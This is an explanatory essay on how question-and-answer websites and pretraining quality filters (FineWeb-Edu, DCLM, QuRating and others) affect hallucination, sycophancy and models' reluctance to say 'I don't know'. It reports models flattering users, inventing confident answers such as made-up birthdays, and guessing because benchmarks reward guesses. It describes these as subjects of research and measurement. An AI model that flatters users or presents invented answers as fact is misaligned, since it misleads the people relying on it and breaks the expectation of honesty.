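The format of the text may also matter as much as its content. OLMo 3's developers used material from FLAN, a collection of tasks with answers, in two stages. It scored −0.032 as plain text in mid-training and +0.122 as chat replies in fine-tuning. That gap is larger than the one between OLMo 3's pretraining and fine-tuning text. The samples may have differed, and the researchers scored whole documents for the plain text but only the replies for the chat. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to compare plain text scores with chat scores.

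It is also unclear how well the direction captures sycophancy. Strengthening it made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic on 20 test prompts but had almost no effect on OLMo 3 at the layer used for these scores. Some of the highest-scoring training examples were ordinary word problems about a "Mr. Johnson". Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring text often contained names and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the score may partly reflect tone.

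Comparing the two Reddit replies with each other avoids the format problem, since people wrote both in the same setting. The preferred reply scored 0.006 to 0.010 higher on average, and it scored higher in about 52% of pairs. In the developers' own preference data, the average difference was 0.020 to 0.025. Reddit users' votes therefore lean only slightly in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

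Those votes came from readers in general. An asker choosing between replies might be more biased toward the one that agrees with them. Running the same comparison on winning and losing answers from Yahoo Answers would test the hypothesis more directly, especially for questions where the asker had already suggested an answer.

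## Why models answer when they do not know

Most people who can't answer a question on an answer site say nothing. Suppose twenty members read the car question and twelve don't know the answer. The other eight post replies, some right and some wrong. Nobody posts "I don't know", although that would have been the honest reply from most of the readers. A model trained on many such pages would learn that an attempt follows a question, and it would give "I don't know" a very low probability even when it had no good answer.

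The last step is an inference, because nobody seems to have trained one model on pages with "I don't know" replies and another on the same pages with those replies removed. Researchers have instead measured how often a question gets no reply.

### Silence on answer sites

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Technical Q&A Site Answer Recommendation via Question Boosting*, counted unanswered questions in Stack Exchange's September 2019 data dump. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2011), in *Analyzing and Predicting Not-Answered Questions in Community-Based Question Answering Services*, followed every question they could collect from one day on Yahoo Answers. The figure for Twitter's developer forum comes from counts in *An Empirical Study on the Characteristics of Question-Answering Process on Developer Forums* (2019).

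| Site | Questions | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Ubuntu | 315,924 | 22.0% |
| Super User | 380,940 | 19.3% |
| Stack Overflow, Python questions | 1,236,748 | 14.2% |
| Stack Overflow, Java questions | 1,581,814 | 13.5% |
| Yahoo Answers, 1 April 2010 | 76,251 | 13.7% |
| Twitter developer forum, to April 2018 | 16,874 | 47.2% |

Yahoo Answers deleted 24% of questions in the education category and 4% in pets because they had no best answer after four days, or eight if the asker extended the deadline. Some of these questions had replies that voters rejected, so the share with no reply at all was probably a little lower. On WikiAnswers, most of the questions in Shachaf's sample had no answer.

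Many unanswered questions never reach a corpus. Yahoo Answers deleted them after a few days, so a crawler had little time to save them. Stack Exchange automatically deletes an unanswered question after a year if it has a score of zero, few views and fewer than two comments, according to a guide on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss the network. Deleted posts don't appear in the data dumps, so the counts above miss them. An unanswered page that stays online has little text apart from the question and the menus, so filters against very short pages may well remove it. Even if the page survives, its text ends after the question, so it doesn't teach a model to write "I don't know".

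The rules also discourage people from admitting ignorance. The same guide tells members to delete posts that don't answer the question, but to vote down wrong answers rather than delete them. A moderator who follows it would remove "Sorry, no idea" from the car page but leave "100 m". Brainly encourages members to answer only if they are sure.

Published counts of "I don't know" replies are hard to find, but people do write them when a site asks them directly. In the message-board thread *Why do people answer amazon product questions, "I don't know"?*, one member explains that Amazon sends shoppers' questions to people individually and offers "I don't know" as a ready-made reply. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that such replies are rare on answer sites because nobody in particular has to respond.

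People who post answers on these sites don't always know the answer, either. In *Why Users of Yahoo! Answers Do Not Answer Questions*, Dearman and Truong (2010) surveyed 135 active members, who gave 595 reasons for not answering a question they had read. Only 107 concerned the member's own time, effort or expertise, including not knowing the answer. The largest group, 230, concerned the question itself, for example that it seemed insincere.

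The members also rated how often they knew the answer when they decided to respond, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). "I know the answer" averaged 5.8, while not knowing it but being able to "find or otherwise provide" one averaged 4.7. Some presumably looked the answer up, which is good practice. But most of those surveyed were top contributors, who may be more willing to answer than other members.

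### Why error-free text still leads to false statements

Wrong answers and a lack of "I don't know" replies in the training text can't fully explain why models make things up. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a well-calibrated base model will hallucinate, or produce plausible false statements, even if everything in its training text is true.

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. It assumes that every training document is an independent sample from the same unchanging source and contains at most one such fact, which is always true. False statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, because for every lunch somebody ate there are thousands they could have eaten. Nothing in the training text indicates which of the lunches it doesn't mention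 are real. The model writes without a prompt, and its calibration is defined over whole facts instead of single tokens.

The argument starts with how often a new document would report a lunch that the training text doesn't mention. A classic estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, divides the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text by the number of documents. If the result is one half, about half of new documents will report an unfamiliar lunch. A calibrated model has to match that rate, so about half the lunches it writes about will be absent from its training text. Since it can't distinguish real unfamiliar lunches from plausible false ones, and nearly all the plausible ones are false, nearly all the unfamiliar lunches it reports will be false.

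For at least 99% of possible training sets, the result is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge M - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $M$ is the share of facts seen only once, $F$ is the number of true facts, $H$ is the number of possible false ones and $n$ is the number of training documents.

Suppose a corpus has a million reports of lunches, and half of them describe a lunch that no other report mentions, so $M$ is 0.5. If there are 2 million true lunches and 2 trillion false ones, and the miscalibration is 0.02, the hallucination rate is at least 0.5 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 47%.

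Removing every wrong answer from every homework site would therefore leave this source of false statements untouched. Correct answers can even add to it. If a student asks which room a chemistry class meets in and somebody answers correctly, the corpus gains one more fact that appears only once. (That is an inference from the formula, and it affects only facts of the same kind.)

The bound doesn't cover the car question, because a model can calculate 50 m from a rule. It also doesn't explain why models invent books and articles, since real titles usually appear several times in a corpus. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store every title. They also acknowledge that real facts overlap and documents with several facts might lead to fewer hallucinations than the bound implies. Post-training can also reduce hallucination, but with some loss of calibration.

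### Telling true statements from false ones

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with two OpenAI researchers in 2025, extends the argument to questions posed in prompts and allows "I don't know" as a valid reply. Its main idea is that writing only true statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

The team imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training source and half are random false ones. The model's own probabilities serve as the test-taker. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of possible false statements. The test-taker can go wrong in two ways:

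- It can accept false statements. If it accepts a tenth of them, each has a probability above $1/E$, so the model must write them more than a tenth of the time.
- It can reject true statements. If a tenth of the true text falls below the threshold, a calibrated model must also produce text from below the threshold about a tenth of the time. True statements are too few to fill that share at such low probabilities, so most of it is false.

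Each kind of statement makes up only half of the test, so the model's rate of false statements is about twice its error rate on the test:

$$\text{false statements} \ge 2 \times \text{test errors} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

Here $V$ is the number of valid statements and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. A question about a birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so $V/E$ is about 0.5%. If the test error is 10% and $\delta$ is 1%, the model would give a false date at least 18.5% of the time.

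For arbitrary facts, this gives the earlier result that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The new version also helps estimate how the missing "I don't know" replies might affect the minimum rate of false answers. Suppose a corpus has 100 million replies, and 20 million of them are the only answer to their question. The minimum is then about 20%, ignoring small corrections. If people had also posted 100 million "I don't know" replies, those 20 million answers would be 10% of the total, and the minimum would fall to about 10%.

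The minimum falls because a calibrated model would now decline about half the time, though it might not decline the right questions. People say "I don't know" based on what they themselves know, so a model that imitated them might decline questions it could answer and still guess at others.

The proof assumes training text without errors. The researchers expect errors to make hallucination worse, but they treat "garbage in, garbage out" as too obvious to need formal analysis. We therefore can't use their theory to estimate how much of a model's hallucination comes from answer sites.

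### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline questions it can't answer. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" points out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. The paper argues that models keep guessing because developers compare them on tests that reward guessing.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by guessing, so it gets its best expected score by always guessing, much as members of Yahoo Answers earned points for any answer. In a review of ten popular tests, nine score answers as either right or wrong, and the tenth may give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

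They propose that each test state a confidence threshold $t$ in its instructions and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | $t$ = 50%, penalty 1 | $t$ = 75%, penalty 3 | $t$ = 90%, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
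| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some human exams, including the American Mathematics Competitions, work similarly.

The calculation is sound, but it only shows what a model should do to maximise its score. The team didn't train models under different scoring rules to see whether their behaviour changed. Developers also don't have to train on the scores they publish, although they have an obvious reason to care about those scores.

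A penalty also helps only if the model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. Post-trained models are often badly overconfident. One that estimates a 95% chance of being right but is right 60% of the time would still answer at the 90% threshold, and would lose three points per question on average. The penalty would usefully expose the problem, but the developer would still have to fix it. The team acknowledge other gaps, such as treating all errors as equally serious and ignoring the many ways of expressing doubt between an answer and "I don't know".

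### Copied, invented and induced answers

The causes discussed so far produce different kinds of false answer:

| Kind | Example | Source | Would error-free training text prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | "100 m" for the braking car | A mistake that people wrote in the corpus | Mostly |
| Invented | A birthday for someone the corpus barely mentions | Lack of knowledge | No |
| Induced | Names for "the 15 Elves of San Salami" | A false or missing detail in the question | No |

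Asking a model the same question several times may help separate imitative falsehoods, which it learned from its training text, from answers it invents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a test from May 2025 in which the open model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A model that had learned a widespread mistake would probably have repeated it. This check is only a rough guide, since a model that knows nothing may also repeat the same guess.

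The elves are Kalai and Vempala's example of a prompt with no true continuation. A model could still respond that it has no idea, but they note that it is unlikely to do so if its training text contains no such retractions.

Answer sites do contain some replies of this kind, but often in places where a model wouldn't learn to use them as answers. On technical sites, members who find a question unclear usually ask for details in a comment. Gao, Xia and their team found about 72,000 clarifying questions among 189,000 comments on Ask Ubuntu questions. The count is rough because it includes almost any short sentence with a question mark. An extractor that drops comments would lose most of these clarifying questions and keep the attempted answers. This could make a model less likely to ask for missing details, but no experiment seems to have tested it.

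Models have trouble with such questions, as the tests with false health assumptions and missing details showed, but changing the prompt can help. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) found that older models were better at recognising unanswerable questions when the prompt hinted that a question might have no answer. They did slightly worse on answerable questions, but the gain outweighed the loss. The models were therefore better at recognising unanswerable questions than their usual replies suggested.

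### How post-training can reinforce a model's own mistakes

Post-training can make an invented answer more persistent. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a question and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. The score depends only on the final answer, but the training reinforces the whole attempt, including the reasoning. In one of their illustrations, the training reinforces an attempt in which the model considers the false idea that Mount Everest is in Arizona, rejects it and then correctly names Everest as the highest mountain.

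The researchers trained six open models on questions about stories and general knowledge. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact. The researchers then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions that each included a false fact from a successful attempt, and tracked how often the models chose it as training continued.

After training on these false facts, the models chose them 4.83 percentage points more often. They chose false facts from questions outside the training set only 0.17 points more often. On the general-knowledge questions, it made almost no difference whether the model had rejected the false fact in its reasoning. The effect was generally strongest on the questions the models found hardest.

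Rewarding a false fact also made the models less likely to decline when asked about it later, by 7.23% on average. This is more direct evidence than the argument about test scores because the researchers observed the change during training, but it concerns rewards for correct final answers, not the published tests.

A model that picks a false fact from a list won't necessarily produce it unprompted in conversation, so Atmakuru and Goyal also measured the probability of the false statements as ordinary text. That probability rose sharply after the models trained on the statements. This makes it harder to trace a false answer to its source by asking the same question repeatedly. A chatbot may give the same wrong answer every time because thousands of students posted it, or because the model once made it up on the way to a correct answer.

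## What quality filters do to question-and-answer pages

A model can learn from a wrong answer only if the page passes the filters, which discard most of the web. Suppose two homework pages have the same question about the braking car. On the false page, the answer is "It travels 100 m, because distance = speed × time and 20 × 5 = 100." On the true page, it is "It travels 50 m, because distance = average speed × time and 10 × 5 = 50." Both answers end with "Hope this helps!" The pages are invented, so we can only infer how each filter would treat them from its design.

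### Blocklists and rules about form

The first filter usually checks only the web address, so two pages from the same homework site will normally pass or fail together. FineWeb's builders blocked a list of adult sites, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open OLMo 3 models, describes a longer list that also covers spam. Builders also block some high-quality sites. According to Wettig and colleagues, the open corpus RefinedWeb left out sites such as Wikipedia and GitHub so that builders could add them separately.

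The next filters are rules about length, punctuation and repetition. To choose its rules, the FineWeb team compared more than 50 statistics in a better and a worse version of the same 2013 crawl, and tested 16 candidate rules by training small models. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that three were clearly worth adding. The table applies these three rules to the two car pages and to a third page on which the only answer is "50 m.", followed by "Thanks!" and "No problem."

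| FineWeb removes a page if | False page | True page | Short-answer page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% or less of its lines end with punctuation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% or more of its characters are in repeated lines | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 67% or more of its lines have under 30 characters | 33% | 33% | 75% |

The page with the false answer passes, and the page with the short but correct answer fails. (These examples are shorter than real pages, and a minimum length rule might remove all three.) FineWeb also uses a rule from C4 that drops any page with a curly bracket. LaTeX, the usual notation for typing mathematics, needs these brackets for fractions, so the rule can remove a correct solution because of how its author typed the formula.

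For OLMo 3, the blocklist, the rules and a language check together cut 252.6 billion pages to 38.8 billion before deduplication, but none of these filters can detect a false answer.

### Similarity to reference text

Builders have also selected pages that resemble text they consider good. WebText, the training set for OpenAI's GPT-2, consisted of pages linked in Reddit posts with a vote score ("karma") of at least three. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered Common Crawl with a classifier trained on WebText, Wikipedia and books.

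*The Pile* (2021) describes an open version of this filter. Its classifier looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and gives each page a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to OpenWebText2, an open imitation of WebText. The filter then draws a random threshold for each page, so that some low-scoring pages survive. The chance of keeping a page is

$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-\alpha},$$

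where a larger $\alpha$ makes the filter stricter. With The Pile's setting of 3, a page with a score of 1 always stays, one with 0.5 has a 30% chance and one with 0 has a 12.5% chance. Overall, the filter kept 24% of pages. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) used the same method and discarded anywhere from 41% of pages at $\alpha = 1$ to 93% at $\alpha = 8$.

The two car pages differ only in a few numbers and the word "average", so they would get almost the same score. That score would probably be low, because people on Reddit rarely link to homework answers.

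Other corpus builders have used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For CC-100, they kept pages that a simple model trained on Wikipedia predicted well. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) points out that this kind of filter also keeps simple, repetitive text. It might even favour a common mistake over a rare one, since familiar wording is easier to predict.

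### Educational value

To build FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb's educational subset, the team had Meta's Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 and told it to focus on primary and middle-school knowledge. The team then trained a much smaller model, the classifier, to predict these scores. It turns a page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. The team kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

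The classifier had an F1 score of 82% at separating held-out pages that Llama had scored 3 or higher from the rest. This measures agreement with Llama's ratings of educational value and doesn't directly measure whether the classifier favors accurate pages. Llama 3 70B could probably solve the car problem and might have given the false page a lower score, but the small classifier doesn't solve the problem. The two pages have almost the same words and subject, so their embeddings, and therefore their scores, should be very close.

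The false page could score quite well because it covers school physics and gives a reason for its answer. The educational prompt in *QuRating* lists clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, and questions and answers as signs of value. A page that only says "50 m." shows fewer of these signs.

A web corpus contains billions of pages, so having a large model read every one would take a lot of compute. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) reduce this by grouping pages with similar embeddings and having a large model score a sample from each group, using the FineWeb-Edu prompt. They keep the whole group if nearly all the sampled pages are good, discard it if nearly all are bad, and otherwise split it and repeat the process. The two car pages would probably land in the same group and be kept or discarded together, even if the large model happened to read one of them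 and detected the mistake.

### The DCLM classifier

The DCLM classifier works much like The Pile's filter but uses different examples of good text. About half of its roughly 400,000 training documents are ordinary web pages. The other half come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of AI-written replies to instructions, and "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each ELI5 example pairs a question with its top-voted answer. The question needed a score of at least 0 and at least three comments, and the answer needed a score of at least 5.

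Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on the top tenth of pages, using different reference texts to choose them. CORE is the average score on 22 tests, where 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score. Guessing on MMLU gives 25%.

| Examples of good text | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4% |
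| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0% |

The classifier also beat more elaborate filters. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the pages it selected scored 30.2 on CORE, compared with 28.6 for one trained on pages selected by AskLLM, which asks a language model whether each page is helpful. This is probably why other dataset builders adopted the classifier. *GneissWeb* (2025), for example, combines it with a classifier of educational value.

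The classifier's training examples make it favour text that sounds like an answer. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that these examples are mostly instructions and questions with answers, not encyclopedia articles or books. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reproduced the classifier and found that many well-written, informative pages scored close to 0%. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat news articles and other text without a question-and-answer style as low quality.

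Both car pages have this style, so they might score well. The classifier again counts words and word pairs, and both answers contain "because distance". Reddit votes on ELI5 have therefore affected which explanations pass the filter, even on sites where nobody voted.

### Vote thresholds

Unlike the filters above, a vote threshold can select directly for true answers, because a reader who knows some physics can vote against "100 m". It requires a source that still includes the votes, such as the Stack Exchange data dumps.

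Suppose a builder keeps Stack Exchange answers with at least three more votes for than against:

| Answer | Votes for | Votes against | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and many readers notice | 6 | 4 | 2 | Removed |
| Right, but few people read it | 2 | 0 | 2 | Removed |
| Wrong, and many readers share the mistake | 20 | 5 | 15 | Kept |

A vote threshold removes some errors, but it also removes correct answers to obscure questions. It is least useful against popular misconceptions, which also do the most harm. Filtering by votes is still better than not filtering, and probably better than keeping only the answers that askers accepted.

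### How filters change the share of forum pages

Wettig and colleagues measured how these filters change the mix of pages in their 200-billion-token sample. They trained a small classifier on labels from Llama 3.1 405B to assign each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. One format covered question-and-answer forums such as Quora and Stack Exchange, and another covered comment sections and general discussion forums such as Reddit. The classifier chose the same format as Llama on 92% of the pages where Llama was confident.

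The researchers then selected the 30 billion tokens that each filter scored highest. They also searched for the mix of formats that would most improve scores on the MMLU knowledge exam and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

| Format | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter | Mix for MMLU | Mix for HellaSwag | Mix for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
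| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 8.7% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% |

Each filter kept 15% of the corpus. Based on the shares in the table, the FineWeb-Edu filter kept a little over a fifth of the text from question-and-answer forums, and the DCLM filter kept nearly half. Quality filtering therefore makes these forums a larger share of the corpus, though still a small one.

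To find the mixes, the team trained 512 models with 50 million parameters each, all on different random proportions of the 24 formats. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to the test questions. They then fitted a statistical model to these results to predict the effect of any mix, and used it to search for the best one. They capped each format at 6.5 times its original share. The team repeated the process for topics.

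They then trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens and gave them nine tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. For the "full mix" in the table, they set both topics and formats to suit the two target tests.

| Training data | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned corpus | 30.3% | 57.5% | 51.6% |
| Format mix for MMLU | 32.0% | 56.3% | 52.2% |
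| Format mix for HellaSwag | 31.1% | 60.6% | 52.7% |
| Format mix for both | 31.7% | 60.9% | 53.4% |
| Full mix | 32.7% | 60.1% | 54.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3% | 56.0% | 54.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter and full mix | 34.2% | 62.5% | 56.2% |
| DCLM filter | 33.4% | 59.0% | 55.1% |
| DCLM filter and full mix | 33.8% | 63.1% | 56.1% |

These results can't separate the effect of forum answers on a model's knowledge from the effects of other formats. The mix for MMLU tripled the forums' share and raised the MMLU score by 1.7 points, but it changed the shares of all 24 formats at once. Academic writing gained 14.1 percentage points of the corpus, compared with 1.6 for forums. The mix for HellaSwag also raised the MMLU score, by 0.8 points, even though it cut the forums' share. Isolating the forums' effect would require changing their share while keeping the proportions of everything else the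 same.

Wettig and colleagues warn that their predicted mixes are sensitive to noise and may not suit larger models. MMLU consists of questions with answers, so forum pages could raise a model's score by teaching it the format as well as the facts. None of the nine tests measures calibration, sycophancy or willingness to say "I don't know".

In another experiment, the team matched each filter's mix of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each category. This gave 84% of the FineWeb-Edu filter's average gain but only 35% of the DCLM filter's, so most of the DCLM filter's benefit came from which pages it chose within a category. The team suggest that page-level qualities their categories don't capture, such as misspellings or factual errors, might explain this.

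The DCLM classifier can't check facts, but it could still reduce the number of factual errors if careless writers make more of them. It would help with a page full of typing errors and muddled reasoning, but not with the false car page, which is as tidy as the true one.

### Filters that try to judge accuracy

Some newer filters try to score facts, but not all of them assess whether the facts are true. For "facts & trivia", one of the four criteria in *QuRating*, GPT-3.5 decided which of two texts contained more facts, preferably obscure ones. In clear-cut cases it agreed with the researchers 92% of the time, compared with over 97% for the other criteria. But a text full of false claims could score well, since the criterion measures how many facts a text seems to contain.

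Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, added a criterion for factual accuracy, which covers correctness, precision, consistency and the absence of unsupported claims. GPT-4.1 mini compared pairs of excerpts, and a smaller model learned to give each text its own score. The probability that text $j$ is more accurate than text $i$ is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_j - s_i)}},$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are their scores. If the true car page scores 2 points higher than the false one, the smaller model gives it an 88% chance of being the more accurate. If the difference is only 0.2, the chance is 55%, which is little better than a coin toss.

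The best version agreed with GPT-4.1 mini on 91.7% of new pairs, averaged over six criteria. Some criteria, such as suitability for primary schools, are probably easier to judge from a text's style than accuracy is. The figure also measures agreement with GPT-4.1 mini, which can make mistakes. GPT-4.1 mini could probably solve the car problem, but the smaller model that scored 322 million documents would have to detect the error by itself. Language models trained on the selected text scored higher overall than models trained on FineWeb-Edu, but Garrod and colleagues ran each comparison once, and the gains were concentrated in particular tests.

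*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English models, included "content accuracy" among its quality criteria and defined it as factual reliability and the use of credible sources. A small classifier learned from 500,000 labelled documents to predict an overall quality rating, so good grammar could make up for doubtful facts. Answers on homework sites rarely cite sources, which might lower the ratings of both true and false answers.

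*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a filter for finding useful factual documents. Its developers trained classifiers with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that the smaller one rejected valuable pages. Running the larger one on everything would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so they first applied filters that needed less compute. This kept about 95% of the relevant documents and reduced the compute required more than tenfold.

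| Filter | What it looks for | Text scored | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational value | 15 trillion tokens | 6,000 GPU-hours |
| *QuRating* | Four criteria, including number of facts | 260 billion tokens | 520 GPU-hours |
| *Gaperon*, English text | Overall quality, including accuracy | 6.5 billion documents | 2,800 GPU-hours |
| *AliceAI*, 8-billion-parameter classifier | Useful factual documents | Whole corpus | Over 200,000 GPU-hours (estimated) |

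*QuRating* took about 2,000 hours per trillion tokens, compared with 400 for FineWeb-Edu on the same type of chip. The other hours aren't strictly comparable because the chips differ. The computing time needed helps explain why builders rely on small classifiers, which are the least reliable at detecting whether an answer is right.

Strict filters also remove good material. The AliceAI team looked at useful factual documents among the top five search results and found that 35% were in their final selection. The filters had discarded another 24%, and the rest had never been collected. The filters had therefore removed about two-fifths of the useful documents that the team had collected.

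The most accurate training text may not produce the most accurate model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared two ways of removing false claims from fine-tuning data. One checked claims against outside documents, and the other used the model's own judgement of what was true. The second method left more unsupported claims in the data, but the resulting models wrote more factual text. This result may not apply to pretraining.

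### Forum data in current open models

Open developers have become less likely to add Stack Exchange as a separate source. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 1.26 billion tokens of selected Stack Exchange questions and answers in the mid-training pool. Web pages in the same pool had to rank in the top 7% on the DCLM classifier and score at least 2 for educational value. OLMo 3's tables don't list Stack Exchange as a source for either pretraining or mid-training. Stack Exchange pages can still get in through Common Crawl, which supplies 76% of the pretraining mix.

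Experiments give some reason for the change. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of their training text with Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code, models trained on weakly filtered web text improved, but the CORE score for DCLM's filtered text fell from 31.1 to 29.9. The sources were added together, so the experiment doesn't show whether Stack Exchange caused the drop. *OLMoE* (2024), a report on a related model, found no consistent gain from adding Reddit and the task collection FLAN to DCLM's text, and its developers were unsure why.

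The OLMo 3 developers sorted web pages by topic but not by format, so they did not set a share for forums. They trained a quality classifier on the two sources of good text that DCLM's classifier used, plus two collections of chatbot conversations. After removing duplicates, they discarded the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones. In one example from the OLMo 3 report, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. If the false car page scored in the top 5%, the model would train on it seven times, even though the developers had already removed any copies from other sites.

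Reddit has a more direct role in OLMo 3's mid-training. The developers chose academic forums and had GPT-4o mini rewrite posts and comments as multiple-choice questions. These "flashcards" make up 5.9% of the mid-training mix. In a trial, a model trained on half flashcards and half web pages scored 3 points higher on MMLU than one trained on web pages alone. GPT-4o mini may correct some mistakes. But if it uses "100 m" from a comment as the correct answer, OLMo 3 will train on that answer without the username, votes or replies that might have cast doubt on it.

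## Experiments that remove, add or rewrite poor data

The most direct way to find out how answer sites affect a model would be to train two models on corpora that differ only in whether they include these sites. Researchers call this an ablation. *Dolma* (2024) describes a typical design, in which the team changed one decision about an open corpus, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on the result, and compared it with a baseline model on eight test datasets.

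No published ablation seems to have varied only answer-site text and measured the effect on false answers, calibration or sycophancy. In the closest experiments, researchers removed Stack Exchange together with other sources, or added posts from a forum that isn't an answer site.

### Removing whole sources

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, divided The Pile into nine groups of sources and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models, each on all but one group. They grouped Stack Exchange with GitHub's code and a collection of mathematics problems. After pretraining, they fine-tuned every model on the same question-answering dataset and tested it on 27 others. The table compares some of these models with one trained on the whole Pile.

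| Group removed | Data left | Web questions | Common-sense questions | Academic questions | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, code and mathematics | 81% | −3.1% | −5.8% | +1.2% | −0.1% |
| Social sources | 99% | −3.7% | −3.5% | +3.5% | +0.4% |
| Wikipedia | 98% | −5.3% | −4.4% | +0.9% | −0.3% |
| Books | 93% | −6.3% | −6.5% | −1.6% | −2.7% |
| Common Crawl | 73% | −6.2% | −8.0% | −5.9% | −4.8% |

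Removing the group that includes Stack Exchange hardly changed the average score, though scores on common-sense questions fell, perhaps partly because of noise. Removing the social sources, about 1% of the text, also lowered scores on web and common-sense questions by more than 3%. An effect that large from so little text suggests that the comparison model happened to do well on those questions. The shared fine-tuning may also have masked differences in how readily the models answer when they don't know the answer.

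Longpre and colleagues also filtered C4 with a classifier that rated pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and selected websites. Removing the worst-rated 9% of the text raised the average score by 2.5%, but removing 54% raised it by only 0.7%. Removing the best-rated 27% lowered it by 3.1%. Mild filtering helped most, perhaps because strict filtering also removed useful text.

### Training on unfiltered web text

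Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether a developer with enough computing power needs filters at all. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the unfiltered DCLM pool. They then applied five filters to the smallest sample:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Approximate tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
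| At least two common words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Little repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All the rules used for RefinedWeb | 13% | 87 million |
| Full DCLM recipe | 2.1% | 14 million |

The team trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the text many times. They measured the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of AI-written text. With little computing power, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But after enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions even after 100 billion tokens of training.

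The full DCLM recipe left so little text that training repeated it many times. To make the comparison fairer, Mohri and colleagues used 100 million tokens of DCLM text, about seven times as much. Models trained on the unfiltered sample still did better when they were large enough and trained for long enough. These results apply to a developer who has run out of new high-quality text and can either repeat the good pages or add poor ones. Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to help developers who lack the compute to train on everything.

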